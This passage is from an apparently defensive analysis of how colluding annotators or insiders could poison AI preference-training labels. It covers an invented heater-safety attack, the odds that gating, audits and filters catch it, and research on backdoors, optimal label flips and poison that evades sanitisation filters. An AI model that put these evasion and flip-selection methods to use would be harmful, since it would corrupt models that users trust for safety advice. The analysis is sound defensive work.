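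This is the best evidence that clustering works outside a simulation, although it comes from one small job. A check for duplicate bank accounts would have found the same six accounts without accusing the honest worker.

SADU would miss the heater colluders. Over the 20 or so comparisons that two annotators share, average similarity would be 0.63 for two honest annotators and 0.60 for an honest annotator and a colluder. With two options the cut-off is only 0.10, so the method would merge nearly everyone into one group, and that group, including the colluders, would pass the gold test. Yuan and colleagues exclude strategic attackers from their study and suggest using other evidence, such as user profiles, to find them.

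Later researchers did study strategic Sybils. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing*, disguises the gold items so that attackers cannot prepare for them, and reduces the influence of Sybils and poor workers when combining labels. Jin and colleagues instead penalise a set of voting weights if it ranks workers very differently from their past approval rates. They compare ranks rather than the rates themselves because inflated ratings may still put workers in roughly the right order.

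In tests on four datasets, the approval method was the most accurate in most settings, slightly ahead of a leading method that used gold items. However, Jin and colleagues simulated the approval histories and based the Sybils' histories on the workforce's average accuracy. An attacker who had earned an excellent record would rank near the top, and the method would help keep his weight high. Inflated approval rates also reduced accuracy in these tests, because good and bad workers became hard to tell apart as rates clustered near 100%.

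These papers use "strategic" in a narrow sense. Wang's attackers want to be paid without doing honest work, and Jin and colleagues' Sybils are less accurate overall than independent workers. Neither kind of attacker behaves like someone who labels 98% of the job carefully.

### Honest people who look like colluders

Two sisters who label from the same home may share an internet address, a computer and a bank account. Students on a university network can share an address with hundreds of strangers. Annotators who took the same training course may misread a guideline in the same way, and skilled annotators will agree with one another because their labels are correct.

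When colluders are rare, even a fairly accurate check for collusion will flag mostly innocent pairs of annotators. The 100 annotators in the invented job make 4,950 pairs. If five annotators are colluding, ten of those pairs consist of two colluders. A check that caught all ten but also flagged 1% of the innocent pairs would produce about 59 alerts, and 49 of them would be wrong.

Requiring two kinds of evidence would reduce false alarms. If shared devices and unusually similar answers each flagged 1% of innocent pairs independently, requiring both would flag about one innocent pair in every two such jobs. But the signals aren't independent for the sisters, who share a computer and may also discuss the work.

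The developer can respond to an alert without dismissing anyone. She can make sure the two accounts never label the same comparison, which takes almost no effort and removes most of the advantage of running both. She can then ask for proof of identity or have someone check the accounts' work before deciding whether to withhold wages.

### Fraud on real platforms

Most of the known abuses in labelling work look like attempts to get paid. Yuan and colleagues give no motive for the ChinaCrowds attack, but the fees are the obvious one. The contributors who sent gibberish to Scale AI's programme for Google also seem to have wanted the pay. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the vendor files left in public Google Docs.

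Jin and colleagues mention an attack closer to sabotage, in which scripts created large numbers of imaginary cars, known as Ghost Riders, on the navigation app Waze and reported false data, so the app showed drivers incidents that had not happened. The attackers deliberately corrupted crowdsourced information, but they weren't labelling data for a model.

None of these is a confirmed case of annotators giving false labels to change what a model learned, but they are still relevant to how well gating works in practice. The Scale case is evidence of weak gating. If people could submit gibberish for a year and still get paid, the same checks would have been unlikely to catch an attacker who did nearly all of his work well.

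### Can HIGH and MEDIUM both be right?

AATMF's HIGH rating for trust gating is reasonable against crude attackers and people who attack repeatedly. Its MEDIUM rating for Sybil controls also seems fair, since they stop cheap fake accounts but do little about real people who cooperate. However, the rating for trust gating partly depends on the rating for Sybil controls.

Suppose the developer gives each annotator 25 gold items, ten of them about heaters, and the attacker lies on half the heater items. He has a 31% chance of passing the gate. If weak identity checks let him come back under a new name after each failure, which *WorkerRep* calls a re-entry attack, his chance of getting in within five attempts is 84%, even though the gate is no less accurate.

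Crude attackers gain much less from re-entry. Someone who flips half of all his answers has a 0.2% chance of passing the usual gold test, so he would need hundreds of accounts to get one through. Against this kind of attacker, gating can be rated HIGH even if the Sybil controls are mediocre.

Gating deserves a low grade against the heater attacker, however good the identity checks are, because he can be a real person with one account, an honest history and a score of 88.2%. AATMF rates vetting and rotating staff only MEDIUM against recruited insiders. That is hard to reconcile with its HIGH rating for trust scores, which the same insiders could easily earn.

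### Residual risks

After gating, the main risk is a competent annotator who lies about one subject. Alone, he would change very few labels decided by vote. He becomes more dangerous if a good score earns him extra voting weight, a place in a small specialist pool or a job reviewing other people's work. The developer can limit the damage by capping each person's weight and assigning reviews at random.

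People outside the platforms cannot easily measure how often accounts change hands. A platform that checks identity only at registration should assume that some of its best-rated accounts now belong to someone else.

An attacker who gets past Sybil controls has either several convincing identities or real recruits. Under random assignment, ten recruits would spoil about ten heater comparisons. A larger conspiracy is probably less likely to succeed, since each new member might talk. Three recruits are easier to keep quiet than ten, and in a ten-person pool of electrical-safety specialists they would spoil about 44 comparisons.

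## The case for auditing labels before training, and what gets past it

Three recruits in the specialist pool would leave about 44 wrong heater labels in the finished file. Before training, an auditor can study all 10,000 final labels and the 50,000 votes behind them. She may find a pattern that nobody could have seen in one annotator's work, and the developer can still stop the training run.

Noticing a wrong label is much easier than recognising an attack, and recognising an attack does not remove the false labels nobody has found yet.

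### Relabelling a random sample

In the simplest audit, an expert answers a random sample of the questions without seeing the existing labels, and the auditor compares the two sets of answers. Suppose the file contains 50 poisoned labels, all about heaters. That is close to what attackers would achieve with three of the ten specialists or 30% of all the accounts. If the auditor samples 500 labels, each poisoned one has a 5% chance of being included, and the chance of meeting at least one is

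1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

But the sample would contain only 2.5 poisoned labels on average, alongside four or five ordinary errors that survived the majority vote. It would typically have seven wrong labels in total, and about one honest job in seven would produce that many by chance.

An auditor can learn more from which subjects the wrong labels fall on than from how many there are in total. If a job covers 50 equally difficult subjects with 200 comparisons each, a sample from an honest job has about a 0.5% chance of containing three wrong labels on the same subject, so three is a sensible number to treat as a warning.

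| Poisoned labels in the file | Sample contains at least one | Sample contains at least three | Average number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 88% | 5 |

With 50 poisoned labels, the auditor would almost certainly notice at least one but have slightly less than an even chance of recognising the attack. If she only corrected the errors in her sample, about 47 poisoned labels would remain. If she suspected the heater labels, she could have the expert relabel all 200 heater comparisons. At $5 a check, the price assumed earlier for writing and checking a gold item, this would add $1,000 to the $2,500 cost of the sample. Relabelling the whole file would cost $50,000, twice what the developer paid for the original labels.

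If the expert is right 95% of the time, she will wrongly dispute about 25 correct labels in the sample, several times the number of real errors. A second expert should therefore check the 30 or so disputed labels without seeing the first expert's answers. After that check, about one correct label and six of the seven real errors would still be disputed.

### Comparing annotators with their peers

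If the vendor hands over the individual votes, the auditor can make a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each subject, and record in each cell how often that annotator disagreed with the final label. For the invented job, the table would have 5,000 cells, each covering about ten labels.

This table would expose the lone heater attacker, who would disagree with nine or ten of the final labels in his heater cell. If every cell held exactly ten labels, the chance that any honest annotator would reach nine disagreements on any subject is less than 1 in 20,000. The auditor would not have to guess the attacker's target, because the table covers every subject.

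It would work against a larger group too. If attackers held 10% of the accounts, each would disagree on about eight of ten heater comparisons. If they held 30%, each would disagree on about five, but around 20 of the 30 attacking accounts would still have at least five heater disagreements, a count that an account would rarely reach by chance.

These results depend on each annotator labelling many comparisons. An annotator who labelled 25, roughly the average in the published part of HelpSteer3, would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one heater question. An adaptive attacker can also lie about only half of his heater comparisons, which would give him about five disagreements out of ten. Seven or eight cells belonging to honest annotators would look at least as bad by chance.

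When each annotator does little work, the auditor can check how often annotators agree on each subject. Five honest annotators would all agree on about 59% of comparisons. If attackers held 10% of the accounts, that figure would fall to 35% for heaters, a drop large enough to notice in 200 comparisons. But it would fall just as far if heater questions were harder and honest annotators got only 81% of them right.

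Error rates do differ this much between subjects in real data. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in a dataset used to test document-sorting software and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters, with no suggestion of sabotage. The original dataset had no published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write some before they could say which labels were wrong.

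A more serious weakness of the table is that the attacker may not choose his targets by the auditor's subjects. If he lied about every product from one brand, his ten lies might fall in ten different columns. The auditor could sort the comparisons again by brand, but she would have to think of it, and every new way of sorting produces more coincidences to investigate.

The auditor can also use the individual votes to check for tampering with very little effort, by rerunning the majority vote and comparing the results with the finished file. This would reveal every label that an insider changed after aggregation, unless the insider could also change the stored votes.

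### Asking a model which labels look wrong

Confident learning, which Northcutt and Jiang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, introduced, uses a model trained on the labels to find the ones that don't fit. For a choice between fixed options, it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into several parts. Train a model on all but one part, have it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. This procedure is called cross-validation.
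2. For each option, calculate the model's average confidence in that option over the items that carry it as their label. This average is the option's cut-off.
3. If an item has one label but the model's confidence in a different option reaches that option's cut-off, count the item as a probable error.
4. Use the counts to estimate how often annotators mistake each option for each other option, and remove about that many of the most suspicious labels.

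The method needs no trusted answers and works with many kinds of data and model. Northcutt and Jiang estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had the broader label "projectile". Removing suspect labels before training moderately improved the accuracy of some image classifiers.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true label. The heater attack breaks this assumption, because a heater comparison is much more likely to have a false label than any other comparison with the same right answer. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how confident learning misses an error when the model's confidence in the true label falls below the cut-off. Poisoning can push the confidence below that cut-off.

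Suppose the 50 poisoned labels make up a quarter of the heater comparisons, and the model predicts labels as well as possible. It would be about 75% confident in the right answer to a heater question and about 99% confident elsewhere. The cut-off, averaged over all subjects, would be close to 99%. The model's confidence on heater questions would fall below that, so the method would count none of the poisoned labels as errors. The auditor would do better to rank all the labels from least to most plausible and read down the list. In this idealised case, the poisoned labels would come straight after the ordinary errors.

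A real model may instead learn to agree with the false labels. Larson and Leach report that the best published accuracy on their dataset is 98.8%, measured against the uncorrected labels. If the test portion has the same 10.5% error rate as the rest, that model must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. An auditor who checked only the documents where the model disagreed with the label would miss all of those. They also found that 35.2% of test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. In cross-validation, near-copies should stay in the same part, or the model may learn a false label from one copy and confirm it on the other.

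Another method compares each label with those of the most similar items. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) tests a version that rejects a label if more than 60% of the item's ten nearest neighbours share a different one. For preference data, the auditor would first have to convert "first" and "second" into something comparable across items, such as whether the annotator chose the more cautious answer.

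If a quarter of the heater labels were false and scattered at random, and cautious answers were always right, this rule would reject about 78% of the false labels and fewer than 1% of the true ones. But an insider who edited the file could put all 50 false labels among 80 similar questions about heaters with tip-over switches. False labels would then be the majority in that group, and the rule would reject about 4% of them and 45% of the true ones.

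The auditor can also estimate each label's influence on the trained model, using a set of questions with trusted answers:

influence of a label = (model's error on the trusted questions when trained with the label) − (its error when trained without it).

A positive result means that the label does harm. Calculating this exactly requires training a new model for every label, or 10,000 models for the invented job, so researchers have developed approximations that avoid retraining. The trusted questions must still include some about heaters. Removing one poisoned label also still leaves 49 others with the same effect, so each may appear almost harmless when tested alone.

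### How the filters perform in tests

Müller and colleagues proposed a simpler method related to confident learning. They train a model on the whole dataset, stopping early so that it doesn't memorise individual labels, and sort the labels from least to most probable according to the model. They delete all the labels before the steepest rise in probability, then retrain and repeat.

They tested this on seven small datasets, each with 100 to 300 training examples and 10% poison. The reported results are for an attacker who falsifies labels and then alters the items to do more damage, and an annotator couldn't alter the items. False positives averaged 0.016 and false negatives 0.022, compared with 0.09 each for deleting examples at random. The figures for random deletion make sense only if these rates are shares of the whole dataset, so the method apparently missed about a fifth of the poison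 and discarded just under 2% of the good examples. It missed from about 4% of the poison on one set of clothing images to 55% on a set of emails.

This is a useful result against crude attacks. The nearest-neighbour rule missed slightly less poison on average than the new method but discarded about twice as many good examples. On clean datasets, the new method still deleted about 1.9% of the data. At that rate, it would delete 190 labels in the invented job, nearly four times the number of poisoned ones.

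Attackers can also design poison to look normal. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five automatic filters that looked for examples far from the average for their label, far from their neighbours, unlike the main patterns in the data, or badly fitted by a trained model. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of examples with each label. Earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade the filters, failed.

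The new attacks got past the defences and, by adding only 3% poisoned data, raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. They worked partly by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each had neighbours that made it look ordinary. Koh and colleagues point out that filters that screen training data are good at spotting errors that arise independently, but an attacker can coordinate his errors.

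Their attackers had large advantages because they could write their own examples, knew the clean training data and the test questions, and faced simple linear classifiers. An annotator who can only choose between two existing answers has much less freedom. The researchers also acknowledge that a human expert might have spotted poison that the filters missed, which is a reason to have people review the examples a filter keeps as well as those it flags.

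A method designed for preference data gives more encouraging results. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons and broke down the models' internal activity into 16,384 features, some of which people can interpret. They kept 32 features that GPT-4o judged highly relevant to safety. They then scored each comparison by how the two answers differed on these features, with a higher score when the preferred answer showed safe features more strongly and unsafe ones less strongly than the rejected answer.

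Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons and retraining raised the smaller model's score on a safety test from 92.30 to 94.20, and the larger model's from 94.86 to 96.46. Removing 4% at random gave 92.97 and 94.32. Targeted removal therefore beat random removal, but by only one or two points. Shi and colleagues did not test whether their method could find false labels that someone had planted, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks. They show that an attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to falsify for the greatest effect.

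Finding most of the poisoned examples without many false alarms is hard. *Insider Training*, a preprint by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the London research programme LASR Labs, tested filters against an imagined insider who wanted a model to favour turkeys or the United Kingdom. The filters were an AI judge, a search for unusually common words and a comparison of meanings. They caught between 2% and 68% of the poisoned examples. False alarms were 3% or less where the data also contained clean examples, except in one test where they reached 16%.

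The best of those results was 68% detection with 1% false alarms. At those rates, an auditor of the invented job would have about 134 labels to read, 34 of them poisoned. That would be excellent, but the poison in that test was about turkeys, which stood out because ordinary prompts rarely mention them. The same filter caught only 6% to 11% of poison about the United Kingdom.

Filters may also fail when a developer applies them to a new kind of data. The researchers set the word filter to flag 10% of clean examples, then ran it on a clean set of harmful requests like those used to teach models to refuse. It flagged 77.6% of them. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose most of her safety training data.

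### Poison that survived 11 defences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden preference, such as admiration for Ronald Reagan, write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned or visibly praised the subject of that preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers often acquired the preference anyway.

The poison survived 11 defences, although that count seems to include a control that deleted a tenth of the data at random. None of the filters in the main detection test caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of tests after random deletion, 64% after filtering by the fully informed judge, and 60% after another model had reworded every answer. Two of the filters caught every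 poisoned example in a more conventional attack, so they can work against some attacks.

This evidence concerns training texts and applies only partly to labels. The preference probably hides in small habits of wording spread over thousands of answers. A label such as "the first answer is better" leaves no room for such habits, and an expert can see that it is false if the first answer recommends leaving a faulty heater on overnight. The share of poisoned examples also affected the result more than their number did, and by default all the training examples were poisoned, compared with 0.5% of the labels in the invented job.

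The result is more relevant to comparisons with no clearly right answer. An annotator who always chose the slightly warmer description of one company could leave a consistent preference in the data without giving any label an expert would call false. Draganov and colleagues did not test preference labels, so this is an inference. They also did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned texts.

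### Guarantees, and audits of the trained model

Some defences limit the damage from false labels without identifying which labels are false. NIST's taxonomy of attacks calls these certified defences. One kind divides the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Because each label belongs to only one group, a false label can change at most one vote.

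Suppose a developer divides her 10,000 labels among 100 models, and the models vote 85 to 15 for the safe answer to a question about a heater. Each false label can change at most one model's vote, which reduces the lead by two, so 34 false labels could not overturn the result. This holds however the attacker chooses them, even if he knows about the defence.

The number of models needed rises quickly with the number of false labels. The safe answer must lead by more than 100 votes to withstand 50 false labels, which is impossible with 100 models. With 200 models, at least 151 would have to choose it, and each would learn from only 50 comparisons, about one of them on heaters. Models trained on so little might not agree that often. The developer would also have to run all 200 models for every answer. The method is better suited to choosing between fixed options than to a chatbot writing paragraphs.

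A related approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise during training so that a limited number of deliberate changes cannot greatly affect the result. More noise gives more protection but obscures more of the information in the honest labels. NIST describes a similar trade-off for differential privacy, which limits the influence of individual training examples and can reduce accuracy. Other training methods tolerate some false preferences but offer no guarantee.

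The developer can also audit the trained model. A rise in unsafe heater advice from 4% to 40% of answers, as in the earlier example, would be obvious without statistics, but only if someone asked about heaters. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, direct questions about the model's preferences raised suspicion in every test of the simple attack, compared with 30% of tests on an unpoisoned model. An automated auditing system hardly distinguished the poisoned model from the unpoisoned one, and direct questioning was much less effective when the model showed the preference only after certain prompts.

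NIST also describes tools that examine a model's internal workings for signs of poisoning. One of them needs thousands of specially trained models as examples before it can detect a poisoned one. A less demanding precaution may be to keep the individual votes and annotator records after training. If a customer later reports bad heater advice, investigators can trace that advice to the labels that caused it.

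### Residual risks

A small attack on an unexpected subject is still the hardest to find. If ten colluders left ten wrong labels in the file, a random sample of 500 labels would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Comparing annotators with their peers would work better, but only if the auditor happened to group the comparisons in a way that matched the target.

On questions where honest people disagree, an audit is no better than a gold check at telling colluders from people who sincerely share an opinion.

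The expert may also make the same mistakes as the annotators if they all follow the same altered guidelines or rely on the same AI model. So she should work from a protected copy of the guidelines and answer at least some questions without AI help.

Finally, an insider can wait until the audit is over and then change the file. The developer can guard against this with little effort by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and checking the file against it immediately before training. The fingerprint has to be stored where the insider cannot replace it.

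## How few false labels are enough to change a model

Suppose a defence removes 95% of false labels, so an attacker must submit 20 for each one that gets through. If it takes 2,000 false labels to change a model, the attacker must submit 40,000, which is four-fifths of all the labels in the hypothetical job. If it takes only 20 to change the model, the attacker must submit 400, fewer than one annotator supplies. The same defence would therefore deserve a HIGH rating if changing a model took thousands of false labels, and a low one if it took dozens.

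Published experiments use anything from seven false labels to several thousand. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the attacker wants and can alter. The number of false labels a defence lets through is therefore not enough to judge how good it is.

### Early results

Two papers from 2024 suggest that the threshold is low. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model trained with direct preference optimisation by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues steered a reward model by flipping 0.3% of the labels, in the case that most favoured the attacker. In a dataset the size of the invented job's, those shares would be 50 and 30 comparisons.

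PoisonBench, a set of tests that Fu, Sharma and colleagues released the same year, covered attacks that made a model mention a particular brand or politician, or made it less helpful when a trigger appeared. Fu and colleagues found that the effect was log-linear in the amount of poison, according to Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* This usually means that each doubling of the poison adds about the same amount to the effect, so going from 0.5% to 1% adds about as much as going from 5% to 10%.

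When the effect is log-linear, a defence that removes most of the poison can still leave much of the attack's success. If each doubling of the poison added five percentage points to attack success, removing 95% of it would subtract about 22 points, so an attack that would have worked 60% of the time would still work 38% of the time. The logarithm falls without limit as the amount of poison approaches zero, so the pattern must break down at very small amounts and can't show where harm begins.

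A backdoor also needs a trigger in the training examples. An annotator can't add one, but he can pick a word that already appears in some questions and give a false label whenever he sees it. The heater attacker does roughly the same thing with a subject instead of a word.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Kusaka and colleagues looked for the fewest flipped labels that would produce a given effect. Their attacker sees the whole labelled dataset and knows how the reward model represents answers. The model scores each answer with a weighted sum of a few thousand features, which are numbers describing the answer.

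If the features stay fixed, training depends on the labels only through one total per feature. Suppose that length is the only feature. Flipping one label where the preferred answer is 30 words longer changes the total as much as flipping three where it is ten words longer. The attacker can flip one label instead of three and get the same reward model. In general, he solves

minimise Σ|ζ| subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O),

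where θ_O is the list of original labels, θ_A is the list from an attack he wants to imitate, ζ is the list of changes he makes instead, and Φ is a table of the feature differences between the two answers in each comparison. Each altered label must also remain a valid one. Standard software can solve this, and the attacker has more substitutes to choose from when comparisons greatly outnumber features. On artificial data, savings appeared once there were about five comparisons per feature.

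The researchers tested the method on real preference data with Phi-3.5-mini and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. Their method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and by 20% to 30% on one of 160,800. The attacker still had to flip about 3,200 labels in the smaller dataset and at least 5,600 in the larger. Some of these reductions weakened the attack. On the larger dataset, Phi's answers became 27% longer instead of 55% longer.

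The method saved nothing on a third dataset, which had only about 3,000 training comparisons. The invented job would have two or three comparisons for each feature of these models, so an attacker would probably save little there too.

Fewer false labels than those thousands may be enough to do harm. Kusaka and colleagues started at 5% and did not look for the smallest share that would noticeably lengthen answers. Their attacker also wanted to change every answer, whatever the subject.

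Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study direct preference optimisation in a simple kind of model, called log-linear, that also scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, flipping a label always pushes the weights by the same amount, however far training has progressed. The attacker can calculate every push in advance and look for a set that adds up to the one he needs. No single push can exceed 2β, where β is a setting of the training method, so

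number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β,

where ‖g‖ is the strength with which the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's target.

The formula suggests why a narrow attack can take few flips. If the attacker wants to change answers on every subject, doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles both the pull against him and the minimum number of flips. If he only wants to change heater answers, another 10,000 comparisons about spreadsheets may add almost nothing to that pull.

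Yang and colleagues tested their methods on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, flipping 7 labels out of 50 in one test and 10 out of 401 in another. They chose the flips first, worked out the target those flips would produce, and checked whether their methods could recover the flips from it. In a direct comparison on 50 labels, both methods found all seven flips, and the slower one took 0.7 seconds.

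The experiments show that a well-informed attacker can find effective flips quickly, but the researchers chose the numbers seven and ten themselves. Seven of the 50 labels is 14%, far more than 0.5%. The model used fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language model, and did not generate text, so the results can't show how a chatbot's advice would change.

### Why documents are not labels

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on much more clean text.

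An attacker who writes a document controls every word, so he can include a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else and follow it with the response he wants. No honest document will pair that phrase with a different response. An annotator can only choose between two existing answers, and honest labels on similar questions counteract the false ones.

Written training examples fall somewhere between documents and labels. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. Adding about 40 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones (1% poison) made the one-billion-parameter model's replies to that dialect markedly more toxic, while its replies to standard English changed much less. The trigger was an ordinary feature of how people write, much as the subject is in the heater attack. But the researchers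 wrote the prompts and had another model write the toxic replies, so they had much more control than an annotator has.

Model size may also matter. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. If that holds for preference labels, experiments on small models understate the danger to larger ones.

### Evidence that it takes many

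*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies a very strong attacker, who knows everything about the training set-up and can add comparisons of his own design to an existing dataset. He wants the trained model to match a complete target policy, which specifies how often the model should give each answer to each question.

Even this attacker may need many poisoned comparisons. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the theory, the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If an attack needed 500 extra comparisons on a dataset of 10,000, it would need about 50,000 on a dataset of a million.

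That is reassuring about attempts to change a model's behaviour in general, but less so about attempts to change only its answers about heaters. Nika and colleagues measure the distance between two policies as an average over questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. If 2% of questions concern heaters, a model changed only on those questions would be at most 0.04 away from the clean model, even if it got every one of them wrong. Evidence that it is hard to move a whole policy a long way is therefore only weak evidence that it is hard to move it by 0.04.

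Developers may also be able to train models that tolerate false labels. Yang, Xu and Lai, who developed the efficient attack, later proposed two such methods, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The developer sets K to the largest number of labels she thinks an attacker could have flipped. Trim-K ranks the comparisons by how hard a flip would push the model and drops the top K. It doesn't have to identify the false labels, because the size of the push is the same whichever answer the label favours. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight.

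The researchers prove that, with up to K flips, the average push on the model after trimming differs from the average push of the full clean dataset by at most

(Ks + S) / N + Ks / (N − K),

where N is the number of comparisons, S is the combined push of the K dropped ones, and s is the largest push among the rest. The limit covers both the honest information that trimming discards and the false labels that survive it.

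Without trimming, however, K flips could change the average by no more than S / N. Trimming's general guarantee is therefore weaker than the one ordinary training already provides: with 53 flips among 10,000 comparisons, its limit on the change could be about three times as large. Trimming can still help if the dropped comparisons are much more influential than the rest and the model can do without them. In tests on three preference datasets, it helped most when the flips fell on high-impact comparisons.

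Trim-K might keep the false heater labels and drop honest comparisons about something else, because two answers that differ only on whether to switch off a heater could have very similar features.

### How both results can hold

The attacker's main obstacle is the honest data that contradicts him. If he wants to change a model's answers on everything, he has to counter the whole dataset, so he needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows. If he targets only heaters, he mainly has to counter the honest heater labels. If he uses a trigger phrase that nobody else has written, almost no honest data contradicts him, which may be why 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes.

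A small share of false labels can also change a model's behaviour on a broad question if honest annotators don't care much about it. They probably have no consistent view on how long answers should be, so flipping 5% of labels can lengthen answers on every subject. Flipping the same share might have little effect on a question where honest annotators nearly always agree.

Chosen flips are also much more powerful than random mistakes. In the log-linear model that Yang and colleagues attacked, K flips can push the weights by at most

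B√(K + μK(K − 1)),

where B is the largest single push and μ measures the similarity of the two most similar comparisons, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical or exactly opposite in direction). If 53 flips push in unrelated directions, their combined effect is at most about seven times that of the strongest flip. If they all push the same way, it can be 53 times. A method that tolerates thousands of scattered mistakes may therefore fail against a much smaller number of false labels on one subject.

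The theoretical attackers also know far more than a typical annotator, who sees 500 comparisons and probably knows nothing about the reward model's features. He can't search the dataset for the most damaging labels to flip, and a majority vote stops many of his lies from reaching the model. An insider with the finished file and a similar public model would be much closer to the attacker in these papers. But lying about every heater question takes no special knowledge, and false labels on similar questions are likely to push the model in similar directions.

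### What 53 wrong labels might do

If attackers hold 30% of the accounts in the invented job, majority voting leaves about 53 wrong labels among the 200 heater comparisons. Those labels make up 0.53% of the dataset, which is close to the share used to plant a backdoor in 2024 and above the share used to steer a reward model, so they could be enough to change a model.

The false labels' share of the whole dataset is a poor guide to the harm they do. If the developer added 90,000 comparisons on other subjects, the share would fall to 0.053%, but the model would still train on 53 false heater labels and 147 true ones. In a backdoor attack, nearly every example containing the trigger can have the label the attacker wants. The colluders can't get that close to full control by choosing a narrower target, because voting would still limit them to about 27% of the labels on it. If they lied about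 only 80 of the heater questions, about 21 would end up with false labels.

A simplified calculation shows how much the details of training could matter. Suppose the model treats all heater questions alike, chooses between one safe answer and one unsafe answer, and learns nothing about heaters from other subjects. With k false labels out of 200, the reward model gives the safe answer a lead of log((200 − k) / k). If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before tuning, the best tuned model gives the unsafe one with probability

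1 / (1 + e^(lead / τ)),

where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

| False heater labels out of 200 | Safe answer's lead | Unsafe answers with τ = 1 | Unsafe answers with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 1% | Almost none |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5% | Almost none |
| 53 | 1.0 | 27% | Almost none |
| 90 | 0.2 | 45% | 12% |
| 110 | −0.2 | 55% | 88% |

With the strong penalty, 53 false labels would make more than a quarter of the answers unsafe. With τ = 0.1, the value that Kusaka and colleagues used in their language-model experiments, the model would follow the majority of the labels, so it would almost never give unsafe advice until nearly half of the labels in the slice were false. Real training may stop well short of this ideal. The model may also learn caution about heaters from honest comparisons about ladders or medicines, or apply the false lesson to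 electric blankets.

Researchers would need to separate the effect of the number of false labels from the effect of their share of the dataset. They could take 200 heater comparisons with known answers, falsify 0, 10, 50 or 100 of them, and mix them into datasets of 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons. Some runs would keep the honest heater labels, and others would leave them out so that nothing contradicted the false ones. They would also compare falsifying labels at random with falsifying labels chosen by someone who knows the model.

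They would train models of several sizes, through both a reward model and direct preference optimisation, and repeat each run several times. Then they would ask each model 500 new heater questions, enough to tell a 4% rate of unsafe answers from a 9% rate.

Majority voting would be a strong defence, even with attackers on 30% of the accounts, if 50 false labels did harm only when the honest heater labels were missing. But if 50 could do harm despite 150 honest labels, a defence that let 53 through would have failed, however small a share of the dataset they were.

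## Whether the defences fail separately or together

If attackers hold 30% of the accounts, majority voting alone leaves about 53 wrong heater labels. The developer has four other defences, and people disagree about how much they add. Optimists think several imperfect defences make a strong one, because an attacker has to get past them all. Pessimists think the attackers who get past one defence are mostly those who would get past the rest, so the later defences add little.

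If three defences each miss 20% of attackers and their misses are independent, 0.8% of attackers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If they all miss the same attackers, 20% do.

Defences that operate independently can still fail together if the same attackers are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose there are three defences, and 80% of attackers are crude while 20% are targeted. Each defence misses 2.5% of the crude attackers and 90% of the targeted ones, or 20% of attackers overall. About 14.6% of attackers, nearly all of them targeted, get past all three defences, which is close to the 20% that would get through if every defence missed the same attackers. A developer who tested each defence separately and multiplied the results would expect only 0.8% to get through, an underestimate by a factor of 18.

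### The lone attacker meets all five defences

The heater attacker has one genuine account, so Sybil controls won't catch him, and he has a 93% chance of passing a gold check with randomly placed items.

The attacker's trust score may depend on the same gold answers as the gold check. If the developer used the same 25 answers and the same pass mark for both defences, everyone who passed the gold check would also pass the trust gate. The attacker's chance of getting through both would still be 93%. If she multiplied the two pass rates, she would wrongly estimate it at 86%.

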